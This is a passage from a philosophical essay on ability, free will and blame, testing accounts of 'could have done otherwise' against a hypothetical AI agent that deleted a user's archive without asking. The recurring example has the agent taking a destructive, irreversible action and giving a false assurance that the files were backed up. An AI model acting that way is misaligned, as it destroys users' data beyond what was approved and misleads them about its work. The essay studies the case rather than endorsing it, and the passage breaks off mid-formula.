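An AI agent can fail in the same way because of an unlucky random draw. Suppose it has written "I'll check with the user before removing anything", which gives it a 0.9 probability of asking at the next step, but the draw falls in the remaining 0.1 and the agent deletes the files. If writing the plan counts as trying, the agent tried to ask and failed, so on the conditional analysis it could not have asked. Replaying the run with the same random numbers only confirms this, because they produce the same failure every time.

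People who test models avoid drawing that conclusion from one failure. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed test item as a missing capability, because the cause may be chance variation in the output, ambiguous wording or an error in parsing the answer. It defines a capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar cases. By that definition, one deletion is weak evidence about whether the unlucky agent can ask.

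Defenders of the conditional analysis can answer that it concerns only specific ability, which the golfer lacked when she missed. Vetter and Jaster point out that this answer implies nobody could ever fail at something she was specifically able to do. If you try to pick up a coin and it slips, for example, you must have lacked the specific ability to pick it up.

Schlosser drops the claim that the conditional is necessary for ability and keeps only the claim that it is sufficient. Compatibilists can accept this because incompatibilists mainly object to sufficiency, and because even in a deterministic world accidents or weakness of will can prevent an agent from acting on a choice. But the account then leaves open whether an agent who would fail through bad luck still has the ability. This gap is serious for AI agents because, when their outputs are sampled, a plan may only make an act likely.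 Schlosser considers requiring only that the choice make the act probable, but keeps the stricter form, partly to avoid a distracting question about how probable the act should be. Engineers can at least measure that probability for AI agents.

### General and specific ability

Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, calls general abilities global and specific ones local, and shows that a local ability can be more or less narrow. Sally has the global ability to sing, but she freezes whenever her aunt is there, so she lacks the local ability-to-sing-when-her-aunt-is-present. The hyphens make the circumstances part of the ability. We could narrow it further by specifying the room and Sally's mood. Whittle calls a local ability all-in when it specifies every relevant detail of the person, the surroundings and whatever prompts the act.

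Someone can also have a local ability without the global one, like a jumper who reliably clears five feet in one unusual set of circumstances but fails in all others. AI agents can show this pattern or its reverse. One agent might ask before deleting files only when its instructions contain a particular phrase, while another might ask before deleting almost anything except folders named "temp".

The distinction matters for the argument against resentment because, as Whittle notes, determinism threatens local abilities at most. An incompatibilist can agree that a person tied to a chair has the global ability to walk, since he walks in many other situations. Similarly, if the agent that deleted the archive usually asks before deleting, nobody needs to deny that it has the global ability to ask. The dispute is about whether it could have asked the user on the occasion it deleted her files.

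### Abilities as dispositions

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara revived the conditional approach by comparing abilities with dispositions such as fragility. A fragile glass packed in styrofoam would not break if struck, because the packaging masks its fragility without removing it. Conversely, a dead wire lacks the disposition to conduct electricity when touched, but it would conduct if touched when connected to a device that makes it live on contact. These examples suggest that simple conditionals describe dispositions badly, so perhaps abilities are dispositions and only the conditional analysis of them was wrong.

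On Fara's version, a person has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do it when she tries in those circumstances. Vihvelin adds that the disposition depends on some intrinsic property of the person which, together with her trying, would cause the act. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* explains how this is meant to handle the counterexamples. The golfer keeps her disposition to hole putts even if a gust of wind masks it, while Lehrer's man resembles the dead wire. The view also accommodates the unlucky agent, since a disposition need not manifest every time.

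A company might filter an agent's messages to users with a separate program that deletes every question, so that customers aren't bothered. The agent writes "May I delete these folders?", the filter removes the question, and the agent, receiving no reply, eventually deletes the folders. On the dispositional view, the agent was able to ask, because the filter only masked its disposition. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe content filters on commercial models in the same terms. They think a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability to produce the blocked output but lacks the ability in that deployment.

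They also hold that the system made up of model and filter lacks the ability altogether. They think where a model ends is largely a matter of convention, and they suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays the same in every test. A person has much clearer boundaries. If the filter is part of the agent, the agent has no disposition to ask users questions for the filter to mask.

Randolph Clarke's reply to the dispositional view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies directly to the filter. Clarke says that if something would stop me when I tried to act, and neither its presence nor its stopping me is up to me, I may still have the capacity to act, but "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity". The agent neither installed the filter nor could remove it. If the user discovered that the agent had tried to ask her, she would presumably redirect her complaint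 to the company. That supports Clarke's view that a masked capacity is not enough for responsibility. The case is less clear if the agent never tried to ask, since the filter then had no effect on what happened.

Whittle argues that outside interference can mask a global ability but not an all-in local one, because the interference is among the circumstances that define the local ability. Whittle concludes that the dispositional view does not show that responsibility requires any kind of ability to do otherwise, or that free will is compatible with determinism.

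The view also has trouble with agents that cannot try. Peter van Inwagen's example is a woman in a coma, whom later writers call Betty. If she tried to raise her arm, she would raise it, since she could try only if she were out of the coma. Fara answers that nothing has a disposition to behave in a certain way in conditions it cannot be in, so a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Clarke objects that the nailed ball is still bouncy. Vihvelin answers that the ability to choose is a bundle of dispositions, including dispositions to form intentions in response to desires and beliefs, and that Betty may lack some of them.

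Vetter and Jaster reply by imagining a more unusual coma, one that prevents any mental state from arising but leaves intact every mechanism that leads from one mental state to another. Betty then has all the relevant dispositions, yet there is a good sense in which she cannot add 279 and 315 in her head. To have an ability, an agent must be able to start the process as well as have the mechanisms to complete it.

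Fara and Vihvelin treat the no-questions agent differently. Fara's answer depends on whether an engineer's intervention counts as a way in which the agent can come to try. Vihvelin can say more simply that training has removed the disposition to form the goal of asking in response to reasons, so the bundle is incomplete. But we can reproduce the peculiar coma in an agent. Suppose an agent normally asks, and an engineer leaves its weights unchanged but, while it runs, holds at zero the internal values that would start it considering the user's interests. The weights still contain the mechanisms that lead from those values to a goal and from the goal to a question. If the dispositions belong to the weights, the agent has all of them but still cannot ask.

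### Counting successes

Defining ability in terms of trying may also be a mistake. Vetter notes that we exercise many abilities without trying, as when someone absent-mindedly scratches her nose. An AI agent may likewise ask its user a question without first planning to. Trying can even get in the way. A brilliant poet may try for days without writing a line, then think of a poem while doing the dishes. If the ability to write poems were a disposition to write them when one tries, she would lack it. These examples matter less for blame, which usually concerns what someone could have done on purpose, but they show that abilities in general are not dispositions to succeed when trying.

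Romy Jaster's own account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises from a 2020 book, keeps the link between ability and intention but does not rely on a single conditional. An agent has an ability if, in a large enough proportion of the relevant cases, it succeeds in doing what it intends. The golfer can hole easy putts because she holes most of them. The unlucky agent could ask because it would ask a question in about ninety in a hundred runs with the same plan.

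The required proportion depends on the act. Vetter and Jaster remark that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in under 9.58 seconds although he almost always fails when he tries. Asking a user a question is not such a feat, so if nine attempts out of ten ended in deletion, it would be misleading to say that the agent could ask.

This approach works well for agents that use sampling, because an engineer can hold the weights, context and plan fixed and vary only the noise. That identifies a narrow, local ability, which is much more relevant to the user's complaint than an average over thousands of other tasks and isn't abolished by one unlucky draw. An incompatibilist will answer that the actual draw was part of the past too. The proportion also covers only cases in which the agent already intends to ask, so it cannot by itself exclude the no-questions agent, which might succeed every time once an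 engineer had installed the goal. An account based on success also has to cover whether the agent can come to have the intention.

### Schlosser's account of the ability to choose

Schlosser supplies that missing part and agrees with incompatibilists that a general ability to do otherwise isn't enough for free will. On this account, an agent is able to do something if three conditions hold:

- The act is in the agent's repertoire, as walking is in most people's and flying by flapping one's arms is in nobody's.
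- If the agent intended to do it, it would do it because of that intention.
- The agent is able to form the intention.

On this account, to be able to form an intention, an agent must have that intention in its repertoire. There must also be a pattern of nearby possible situations in which the agent has a reason to do the act, forms the intention for that reason and behaves with at least minimal consistency. For example, someone who would refuse to vote for a candidate because he took bribes from three companies should also refuse if he took them from four.

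This stops the regress because the ability to choose depends on reasons, and nobody chooses what reasons there are. Schlosser thinks it would make no sense to demand control over reasons, since agents are supposed to respond to them, not decide what they are. The account also deals with the earlier human cases. A person with a spider phobia does not have the intention to touch a spider in his repertoire, and Betty does not have the intention to raise her arm in hers. The demonic implant removes the physical basis of the act itself.

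In the deleted archive case, we could apply the test by giving the agent reasons to ask. The user might mention that she still opens the old files, that the folder holds signed contracts, or that it contains her only copies of some photographs. The agent meets the conditions if, in each case, it would plan to ask because of what she said, and would ask because of that plan. A thermostat also responds to new input, but here the input supplies a reason, which must lead to an intention and then to the act.

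The table compares this account with the conditional analysis and the dispositional view. It uses a version of Schlosser's conditions in which the intention only has to make the act highly probable, as Jaster's account suggests.

| Agent | Conditional analysis | Abilities as dispositions | Schlosser's conditions with high probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never forms the goal of asking | could have asked | depends on the version | conditions not met |
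| Plans to ask but has an unlucky draw | could not have asked | could have asked | could have asked |
| Has its question blocked by a filter | could not have asked | could have asked (masked) | conditions not met |
| Has the relevant inner values held at zero | could have asked | could have asked | conditions not met |

The modified conditions do best, but they are only sufficient for ability, so an agent that doesn't meet them may still be able, though this account gives us no reason to say so. Much also depends on what counts as being in an agent's repertoire. With a phobia the answer seems obvious, but for a language model we would have to decide how many contexts to try before concluding that a goal is outside its repertoire. The account also concerns intentions, and Keshet would presumably deny that a line of generated text amounts to one.

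A successful repair would still not prove compatibilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes van Inwagen's point that a conditional analysis is a premise of the compatibilist's argument and needs defending. Incompatibilists argue that nobody in a deterministic world can do anything except what she actually does. If their arguments are sound, any analysis that says people in such a world can do otherwise is wrong, even if it handles the cases of phobias and filters.

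### Capability in machine learning

Developers often say what their models can and cannot do, usually without a theory of ability. Harding and Sharadin provide one by adapting the conditional analysis. Roughly, they hold that a model can do a task when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, in which the model reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task.

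A reliability requirement rules out success by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any answer, including a polite question about deleting files, but it has almost no capabilities. So a program can have a real chance of producing a question without having the ability to ask one.

The proposed test for whether a model is trying is deliberately minimal. The output should change when a relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24 but not when "+" becomes "plus". A model told to output 57 whatever the question would fail this test, even though its answer was correct. An evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and checks how often the rest succeed.

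This makes sense of safety training, which may leave a model just as capable of producing hate speech but much less likely to try. But if the training worked so well that the model never tried under any prompt, Harding and Sharadin admit that it would seem to have lost the ability, even if the conditional remained true. This is Chisholm and Lehrer's problem, which the no-questions agent also illustrates. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible amendment, which requires that some act be practically available to the model and that trying it would lead to success. For a model that only produces text, they would measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would carry out the act.

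Even with the amendment, a capability in this sense is less than the ability that responsibility is said to require, because it is a general ability that one favourable set of conditions is enough to establish. Suppose the agent in the deleted archive case asks before deleting only when a long and carefully worded prompt tells it to. It has the capability to ask, but it may have been unable to in the context it had when it deleted the files. This breadth helps a safety tester, who wants to know what a model might do under any prompt that someone could think of, but not the user who lost her files, who wants to know what the agent could have done with the messages it had.

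The thin notion of trying is also too weak to support blame. A thermostat would pass a similar test for being directed at keeping the room warm, because its output changes with the temperature but not with the color of the walls. Harding and Sharadin call models non-agents for convenience and say that nothing in their account depends on the label, but responsibility is harder to separate from agency. The user can fairly blame the agent for not asking only if it could have formed the intention to ask because her files mattered to her. A model can have the capability to ask questions without being able to form an intention for that reason.

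## The incompatibilist reading, with the past and the laws held fixed

Schlosser's conditions concern what an agent would do if it had other reasons, whereas incompatibilists ask about the situation as it actually was. On the unconditional reading, the agent could have asked before deleting the archive only if it might have asked given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, compares a woman making up her mind to a traveller at a fork in the road. She has free will if she is at least sometimes able to take more than one of the forks. If she could not have chosen differently, it seems unfair to blame her for her choice.

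### Fault and the ability to do otherwise

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, turns that sense of unfairness into an argument. If his cat starves while he is on holiday and he says it is Henry's fault, we expect to hear about something Henry should have done and didn't, such as feeding the cat as he had promised. If Henry had asked beforehand which of two things he ought to do, "You ought to feed the cat" would have been the right answer only if he was able to feed it. So if people are never able to do anything except what they do, there is never anything else they should have done, and nothing is anyone's fault.

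The user who lost her archive would say the agent should have asked her. By this argument, her complaint is right only if the agent was able to ask. Van Inwagen requires only that the agent was able to act otherwise on some occasion, not necessarily at the moment of the harm. An agent that could no longer ask when it deleted the files might still be at fault if it had earlier been able to avoid telling her they were backed up.

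The argument against resentment doesn't apply to the stopped payment. The agent did what it should have done in that case, so the user isn't claiming that it ought to have acted differently. Extending step (2) to gratitude requires a separate reason.

Van Inwagen also warns that "could have" is ambiguous. "You could have ended my career" may mean that someone's careless remark at a press conference nearly ended it, or that he had the power to end it and held back. Only the second meaning concerns ability, and van Inwagen thinks incompatibilists should start from that one. Their premise is that a responsible person was able to do otherwise. They have to argue for the further claim that she might have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances.

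### The Consequence Argument

The best-known argument for the incompatibilist reading goes back to Carl Ginet in 1966, and van Inwagen put it in its standard form in 1983. It relies on the idea that if we have no power over some facts, we have no power over what follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a poker player, Diamond Jim, who holds two pairs. He has no power over the fact that his opponent draws a straight flush, or over the fact that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he has no power over the fact that he loses.

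Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out van Inwagen's version in symbols. $N p$ means "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". The box $\Box$ means "necessarily", and the sign $\vdash$ means that we may infer what stands on its right from what stands on its left. There are two rules:

$$\text{Rule } \alpha:\; \Box p \vdash N p \qquad\qquad \text{Rule } \beta:\; N p,\; N(p \to q) \vdash N q$$

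According to rule α, nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. Rule β is the poker player's inference. Let $P_0$ describe the whole state of the world long before there were people, let $L$ state all the laws of nature, and let $P$ be any truth, for example that a certain man lied this morning.

1. $\Box((P_0 \land L) \to P)$. This is what determinism implies.
2. $\Box(P_0 \to (L \to P))$. This rearranges line 1.
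3. $N(P_0 \to (L \to P))$, from line 2 by rule α.
4. $N P_0$. Nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. $N(L \to P)$, from lines 3 and 4 by rule β.
6. $N L$. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. $N P$, from lines 5 and 6 by rule β.

So if determinism is true, the man had no choice about whether he lied. Since $P$ could be any truth, the same goes for everything anyone has ever done.

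### The same argument for one machine

Line 1 needs determinism to be true of the whole universe, but for an AI agent, arithmetic can take its place. Let $F$ state the agent's weights, its context when the session began, the contents of the user's disk, and every random number the program drew. Let $E$ state that the machine carried out its procedure on these correctly, and let $D$ state that the agent deleted the files. Then

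$$\Box((F \land E) \to D)$$

is true in the same way that anyone who multiplies 6 by 7 correctly must get 42. We also have to read $N$ more narrowly, as "and the agent had no choice about it", because the developers did have a choice about the weights and the user chose what to write. The agent picked neither its weights nor its random numbers, which gives us $N F$. It had no say in whether the chips worked, which gives us $N E$. The remaining lines go through as before and end in $N D$, that the agent had no choice about deleting the files.

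The argument has to start from the beginning of the session. By the decisive step, the context contained text that the agent had written itself, including the false assurance about the backup, and it would be unfair to assume that the agent had no choice about that. At the start there was only what other people had supplied. (This supposes that the user sent one message and then left the agent to it.)

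The argument doesn't require determinism to be true of physics as a whole. Even if radioactive decay is pure chance, these numbers and this procedure still yield a deletion, as long as the chips compute correctly. Someone who thinks that people escape the original argument because determinism is false may therefore accept the version about AI agents. But this version also holds the random numbers fixed, which the original doesn't, and some of them may not exist until the session is under way. In that case, the reason for $N F$ is that the agent doesn't control the draws, not that they are already in the past.

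### A coin that nobody tossed

Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that the two rules can lead from truths to a falsehood. The rules imply that if nobody has a choice about $p$ and nobody has a choice about $q$, then nobody has a choice about "$p$ and $q$". Suppose I don't toss a coin but could have. I have no choice about whether it fails to land heads, or about whether it fails to land tails, since I can't control which side it lands on. But I do have a choice about whether it lands on neither side, because I could have tossed it. Rule α seems beyond doubt, so rule β must be invalid. Van Inwagen conceded this.

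His repair was to change the operator. In a later version he calls a truth untouchable if nobody is able to act in such a way that, if he did, it might be false. I am able to toss the coin, and if I did, it might land heads, so "the coin does not land heads" is no longer something I can't touch. With $U$ for "it is an untouchable truth that", Hausmann reports Alexander Pruss's proof of a simpler rule:

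$$U p,\; \Box(p \to q) \vdash U q$$

If $p$ would still be true whatever anyone did, and $p$ can't be true without $q$, then $q$ would still be true whatever anyone did. Hausmann extends this proof to van Inwagen's own rule, using standard principles for reasoning about what would have happened. The AI version, with "$F$ and $E$" as $p$ and $D$ as $q$, is also valid as long as we ask only what the agent is able to do.

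Hausmann points out an odd consequence of the new definition: a barber who can shave himself and does so is "able to falsify" the claim that 2 + 2 = 5, simply because he acts and the claim is false. This doesn't undermine the proof, but "untouchable" clearly means something different from "nobody has a choice about it". We therefore can't assume that the premises about the past and the laws are as obvious in the new sense as they were in the old one, and Hausmann's proof doesn't establish whether they are true.

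### Lewis's reply

David Lewis denied one of those premises in a 1981 paper. Van Inwagen thinks it is the finest essay ever written in defence of compatibilism, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Free Will*. Lewis held that a man who keeps his hand down in a deterministic world may still be able to raise it, although a law of nature would have been broken if he had. It doesn't follow that he is able to break a law, because raising his hand would neither break one nor cause one to be broken. A small departure from the actual laws would have come first, and his hand would have gone up as a result.

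Other compatibilists hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares their claim to a woman's remark that she would be much richer if she were dancing on the French Riviera. Dancing wouldn't make her rich, but she would be there only if she already had money. Similarly, the man who keeps his hand down can't change the past, but if he had raised his hand, the past would have been different.

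Van Inwagen answered that even Lewis's modest ability amounts to a power to perform miracles. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, think that the word "broken" misled him, and that Lewis meant only that the laws in the imagined situation differ from ours.

Van Inwagen's objection is weaker when applied to AI agents. A compatibilist would say that the agent was able to ask, and that if it had asked, some number in $F$ would have been different or the machine would have made an error. Neither would be a miracle, since a random number could easily have come out higher and memory chips do occasionally fail. The agent also doesn't need the power to change its weights retroactively.

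An incompatibilist can reply that our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past, a principle that van Inwagen (2025) defends in *Ginet's Principle*. On this principle, anything the agent was able to do must continue its actual history. The two sides now disagree about the claim that the Consequence Argument was supposed to prove. If the agent was able to ask, then $F$ and $E$ are not both beyond its touch, and if it wasn't, they may be. So the argument gives a compatibilist little reason to change her mind unless she already finds Ginet's principle convincing.

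But Lewis's reply doesn't show that the agent was able to ask. Someone could just as well say that a thermostat was able to leave the heating off, and that if it had, the room would already have been warmer. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against van Inwagen but thinks Lewis's view needs a broadly conditional account of ability, because without one it can't rule out that we are able to perform miracles. The dispute therefore returns to the conditional accounts and their repairs.

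Sekatskaya and Schurz hold that a person could have done otherwise if there is a possible situation, with the same laws and a different past, in which she does otherwise because her passing desires are different. That situation must match the actual one in every circumstance that mattered to her act. It must also keep her "personality frame" the same, which includes her lasting traits, her skills and her desires about which desires to act on. A man with a gun to his head can't refuse to hand over his wallet, because his wish to live is part of his frame. Lehrer's man can't take a red sweet, because his aversion to red sweets is part of his frame. On this account, the no-questions agent couldn't have asked, since training made its indifference to questions a lasting trait. An agent with a passing urge to free up space might have been able to ask. However, Sekatskaya and Schurz also say that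 mosquitoes and primitive robots aren't free, because they have no such frame. It is far harder to show that an AI agent has desires about its own desires than that it has goals.

### Whether the calculation is the agent's own deciding

Michael Slote objected in 1982 that powerlessness doesn't always pass from facts to their consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Slote holds that something is unavoidable for a person when it bypasses her agency. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon is unavoidable for me because nothing I decide affects it. The Consequence Argument moves from facts like that to a person's own acts, which do depend on what she decides.

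In the case of the deleted archive, the objection would be that computing scores from its weights and context is how the agent decides, if it decides anything, and not something that happens to it. A broken messaging tool would stop the agent from asking even if it decided to ask. The weights don't obstruct it in that way, because without them there would be no agent.

Pruss's rule doesn't mention agency, so Slote's point can't show that the repaired argument is invalid. It works better as a challenge to the argument's importance. Perhaps the deletion was untouchable and still came about through the agent's deciding, and perhaps only the kind of powerlessness that bypasses agency excuses anyone. That is a good reply on behalf of people, who certainly decide things. On behalf of an AI agent it assumes that the calculation is a case of deciding, and the bending of the metal strip in an old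 thermostat doesn't bypass the thermostat either. (List objects to the argument on other grounds, that an agent's options belong to a level of description at which the calculation doesn't appear.)

### Pseudo-random and physical draws

Whether sampling noise gives an AI agent alternatives on the unconditional reading depends on where the noise comes from. Most software uses a pseudo-random routine, which starts from a number called a seed and calculates each new number from what came before. Given the same past and the same laws, the routine produces the same numbers every time, so it opens no alternative, however unpredictable the output looks to the user.

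A physical generator measures something such as electrical noise or the timing of radioactive decays. Whether anything else might have happened with the same past then depends on whether quantum events are truly undetermined, which physicists dispute. Many systems combine the two methods by using a physical measurement to seed a pseudo-random routine. If the seed was set an hour before the user wrote her message, the draws were already settled when her request arrived.

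Suppose that quantum events are undetermined and that an engineer replaces an agent's pseudo-random routine with a quantum device. The agent's odds, goals and treatment of users stay the same. On the unconditional reading, the agent now has alternatives that it lacked before, but it is hard to believe that it has also become open to blame. Incompatibilists can agree, because they say only that open alternatives are necessary for responsibility. With the new device, the agent might have asked, but van Inwagen's distinction between the careless remark and the act of mercy is a reason to doubt that it was able to ask.

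### Eighty answers to one prompt

An agent's output can vary even without sampling noise. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test on the language model Qwen3-235B. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, so that it always took the most probable token. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

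The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the order varied with batch size. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the server adds up the numbers for each request. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the researchers rewrote the calculation so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the system slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

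Step (3) of the argument against resentment is that training and inputs fix what an AI agent does. If "inputs" means only the agent's own context, the test shows that this can be false even under greedy decoding. If "inputs" also covers the other requests on the server, the claim holds, because the same set of requests produces the same outputs. Those requests were part of the past, so they are another item in $F$, and the variation gives the agent no alternative on the unconditional reading. An engineer who restored the weights and the context but not the other requests might fail to reproduce the deletion.

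Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change a greedy choice only when two tokens are almost equally probable. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, rounding errors would hardly ever turn a deletion into a question directly. But they might change a word early in the session, which might change how the later text develops. Whether the user kept her files could then depend on how many other people were using the service at the time. That dependence would make the agent less predictable without giving it more control.

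### A thousand reruns of the deletion

Van Inwagen has also argued that true randomness would not help. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes the argument from a 2000 paper. In it, Alice is deciding whether to lie, nothing determines her choice, and she tells the truth. God then returns the world to the moment before her decision and lets it run again, many times. Suppose that after about a thousand replays she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Van Inwagen thinks that as we watch the proportions settle, we will become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance.

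With people, replaying a decision is only a thought experiment, and we don't know how it would turn out. Pruss (2022) lists three possible results: the proportion might settle at some number between 0 and 1, every replay might go the same way, or the proportion might never settle. With an AI agent, we can say which to expect. If an engineer reruns the decisive step in the deleted-archive case 1,000 times with fresh noise, the agent will ask first in about 300 runs, with about a 95% chance that the count falls between roughly 270 and 330. If God rewound the world instead, a pseudo-random routine would return to its earlier state too, and all 1,000 runs would end in deletion.

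An incompatibilist can argue that the agent doesn't control which runs end in a question. It has the same weights, context, goals and written plan in all 1,000 runs. The 300 in which it asks differ from the other 700 only in the number drawn, which doesn't depend on anything the agent values or has noticed. The odds do depend on the agent, since a more careful one might ask in 999 runs out of 1,000, and a user could reasonably prefer it. But the weights and the context fix those odds, so the incompatibilist can apply the Consequence Argument to the odds and van Inwagen's replay argument to the draw, and conclude that the agent settles neither.

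*Free Acts and Chance* sets out the replay argument in two claims. The first is that steady proportions across replays show that each act has a definite objective probability, and the second is that an act with such a probability can't be free. Most critics attack the second claim. They have a point, because people often succeed at things they had only a certain chance of doing. Shabo's version, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, doesn't rest on probabilities alone. Shabo challenges believers in undetermined free acts to explain how those acts differ from openly randomised results, which nobody would count as exercises of free will. An AI agent's sampled output is such a result, and Keshet thinks that alone is enough to deny that sampling is choosing.

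### What libertarians would require of an AI agent

Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe people have free will. (The name has nothing to do with the political view.) They must explain what makes an undetermined act more than an accident, and they have two main answers.

Robert Kane's answer begins with cases in which chance affects whether someone succeeds but doesn't excuse them. A man swings his arm down on a glass table, meaning to break it, but an undetermined tremor in his nerves gives him only an even chance of succeeding. If the table breaks, he is responsible, because he did what he was trying to do. Kane thinks hard choices resemble this, except that the person is trying to do two things at once. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She is trying both to stop and help and to get to her meeting, and the conflict makes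 the outcome undetermined. Whichever she ends up doing, she does through her own effort and for reasons she accepts as her own.

The archive agent would come close to this if it were trying both to free up space and to protect the user's files, and if the odds of 0.7 to 0.3 reflected the strength of those two efforts. But the sampler's noise doesn't come from any such conflict, since the program draws a number in the same way when the agent is choosing between "big" and "large".

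Kane also requires "ultimate responsibility". As van Inwagen quotes the condition, the agent must be responsible to some degree for anything that was a sufficient condition, cause or motive for the act. Kane thinks people meet it because their earlier hard choices helped to form their characters. An AI agent's weights don't change while it works, but if it was trained with reinforcement learning, its past acts did help to form it. Training shifted the weights towards whatever scored well among the model's own attempts, and sampling noise affected which attempts it made. However, the developers decided what would score well, and the early attempts would count towards ultimate responsibility only if the model was already responsible for them.

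The other answer is agent causation. On this view, the person herself causes the act, and her causing it isn't just one brain event leading to another. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame use van Inwagen's replay argument against this view. Before Alice decides, everything about her is consistent with her causing either LIE, the brain event that would lead to her lying, or TRUTH, the one that would lead to her telling the truth. If God replays the moment thousands of times, she will sometimes cause LIE and sometimes TRUTH, so the outcome again seems to be a matter of chance. A defender can answer that this objection misses the point of the theory, which is that Alice settles the outcome of each replay.

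That answer is hard to give for an AI agent. The weights, the context, the load on the server and the number drawn account for the output completely, which leaves nothing for the agent as a whole to cause. If the draw was physical, a defender might suggest that the agent caused it, but the generator may serve many programs, and another user's request would have received the same number if it had arrived a moment earlier. An agent-causal theorist would require an AI agent to have a power to settle its acts that doesn't reduce to the calculation and the draw, and we have no evidence that any AI agent has one.

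Libertarians can therefore treat people and AI agents differently, on the grounds that people have open alternatives and some control over which they take, while an AI agent has at most the alternatives. This distinction is only as well supported as their account of that control. Van Inwagen, who believes in free will, admits that he can't explain it and calls it a mystery.

### Hard incompatibilism

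Derk Pereboom thinks that people also lack the control that moral responsibility requires. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he argues that we aren't responsible for our acts if earlier causes determine them, partly by comparing ordinary people with victims of manipulation. He argues that we aren't responsible if undetermined events cause our acts either, because then nothing about us settles which acts occur. Agent causation, in which people themselves cause their acts without being determined to, would give us the control we need, but Pereboom thinks that our best physical theories give us no reason to believe in it. He concludes that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, in which a person deserves it just because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming her does any good.

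If Pereboom is right, the user is wrong to resent the agent that deleted her archive, but she would also be wrong to resent a human assistant who deleted it out of spite. Someone who wants to keep resenting human colleagues therefore can't use his argument to exempt AI agents.

Pereboom thinks we would have to give up resentment, because it includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves it, but could keep hurt, disappointment and moral protest. We could also keep a kind of blame that aims to protect people, repair relationships and help wrongdoers improve. After losing her files, the user could still object to the false assurance, take away the agent's permission to delete anything, and demand changes from the company that sold it. Repairing a relationship makes less sense here unless she already had one with the agent.

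The incompatibilist reading undermines gratitude less than resentment. Pereboom accepts that gratitude usually involves thinking of someone as praiseworthy, and we would have to give up that part. But we can be thankful to a small child for a kindness without thinking she is morally responsible for it, and we can take pleasure in what she did for us. The user whose payment the agent stopped could be thankful in a similar way. Part of what we value in the child's case, though, is her affection, and we can't tell from the agent's fixed weights or random draws whether it has anything similar.

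## Alternative possibilities at the level of the agent

Libertarians think that a free agent needs alternatives that are really open, and that determinism would close them. Christian List accepts the first claim and denies the second. On his view, which he calls compatibilist libertarianism, several acts can be open to an agent even if the underlying process allows only one outcome. The view is attractive for AI agents because its defenders can admit that the underlying process is a calculation.

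### List's objection to the conditional analysis

In *Mechanical Choices*, List (2023) replies to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends a two-part version of the conditional analysis. Moore requires that a person would have acted otherwise if she had chosen to, and that she would have chosen to if she had wanted to badly enough. The second part is meant to excuse people such as drug addicts whose cravings are too strong for them to choose against.

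List's objection is that both conditionals can be true of someone who could not have acted, chosen or wanted otherwise. The nearest situation in which the "if" part is true may be very remote. In a deterministic world, the universe might have to have begun differently. The no-questions agent would presumably satisfy both conditionals too, although no message could make it want to ask.

List admits that followers of G. E. Moore will see this as a feature of their analysis, and that his objection relies on incompatibilist intuitions. Phobia cases rely less on those intuitions, because most compatibilists also want to say that Danielle could not have picked up the blond puppy.

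### A model with two exact states

List's *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (2014) distinguishes physical from agential possibility. Physical possibility depends on the state of the world in full detail, while agential possibility depends on a coarser description of the agent and its surroundings, which may be compatible with more than one future.

We can apply this to the deleted archive. The exact state of the system covers everything that affects what happens next, including the weights, the context and the state of the random number generator. The agent's state covers only its beliefs, goals and options, along with whatever features of its surroundings a good theory of its behaviour would mention. Many exact states can amount to the same agent's state, but no exact state amounts to two. Here are two exact states in which the agent has a 0.7 probability of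 deleting the files:

| Exact state | Next random number | Agent's state | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | deciding what to do with the files | deletes them |
| 2 | 0.86 | deciding what to do with the files | asks the user |

If we fix the exact state, one future remains. If we fix only the agent's state, two remain. Let $\sigma(s)$ be the agent's state that an exact state $s$ amounts to, and let $f(s)$ be the act that follows $s$. The acts open to an agent in state $a$ are then

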